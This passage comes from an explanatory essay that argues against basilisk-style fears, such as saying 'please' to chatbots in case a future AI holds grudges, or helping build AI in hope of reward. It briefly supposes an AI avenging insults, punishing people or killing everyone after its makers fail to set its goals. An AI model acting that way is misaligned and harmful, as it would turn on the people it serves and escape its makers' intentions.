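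A person's association with a strange idea can be a reason not to take their word for things, but it has no bearing on evidence that doesn't depend on their word, such as METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, the fact that experts such as Hubinger are afraid of AI doesn't make the basilisk more plausible, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had helped it.

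### Saying "please" to a chatbot

Some people are polite to chatbots in case a future AI holds rudeness against them. This is a mild form of basilisk-style reasoning, and acting on it takes very little effort. The earlier objections still apply, and the AI would also need to have a record of the conversation and care whether people had been polite. It might equally hold politeness against them, because pleasantries took up its predecessors' time.

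A chatbot is unlikely to hold a grudge against someone who insulted it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) explains that the commercial models of early 2024 did no computing between messages and did not learn from users in real time. A conversation affected only its own continuation, unless the company later used it as training data. Some of these limits are looser in newer systems, but a system that keeps a record of an insult doesn't necessarily have a reason to avenge it.

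People have good reasons to be polite to AI that don't involve fear. A person may want to keep the habit for when she talks to people. A language model continues the text it receives, so a courteous message may well get a more courteous reply. Some people think AI systems might have experiences, now or later, and don't want to risk being cruel. Shanahan and Singler see little argument or evidence for taking seriously a model's claims to be conscious, but someone less sure could treat the model kindly for its own sake, as she might treat an insect.

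A person who says "please" to an AI can check whether fear is the reason by asking whether she would still say it if she knew no AI would ever find out. If she would, fear isn't what makes her polite. If she wouldn't, saying it does no harm, but she might try leaving it out now and then, especially if she has started going back to old conversations to add an apology.

### Joining the winning side

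Some people may help build AI in the hope that it will treat its helpers well. Most other reasons for taking such jobs have nothing to do with the basilisk. An engineer who expects AI companies to prosper may join one for the salary, which an existing employer has agreed to pay. Another may believe that if careful people don't build powerful AI, careless people will. That reasoning can be self-serving, since people at every company can believe that theirs is the careful one, but it is about competitors whose conduct anyone can observe.

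People who expect gratitude from the AI itself have no grounds for doing so. Once it exists, it would gain as little from rewarding its early helpers as from punishing everyone else, and it has made them no promise. If its makers fail to give it the goals they intended, the outcome may be bad for everyone, including those who helped.
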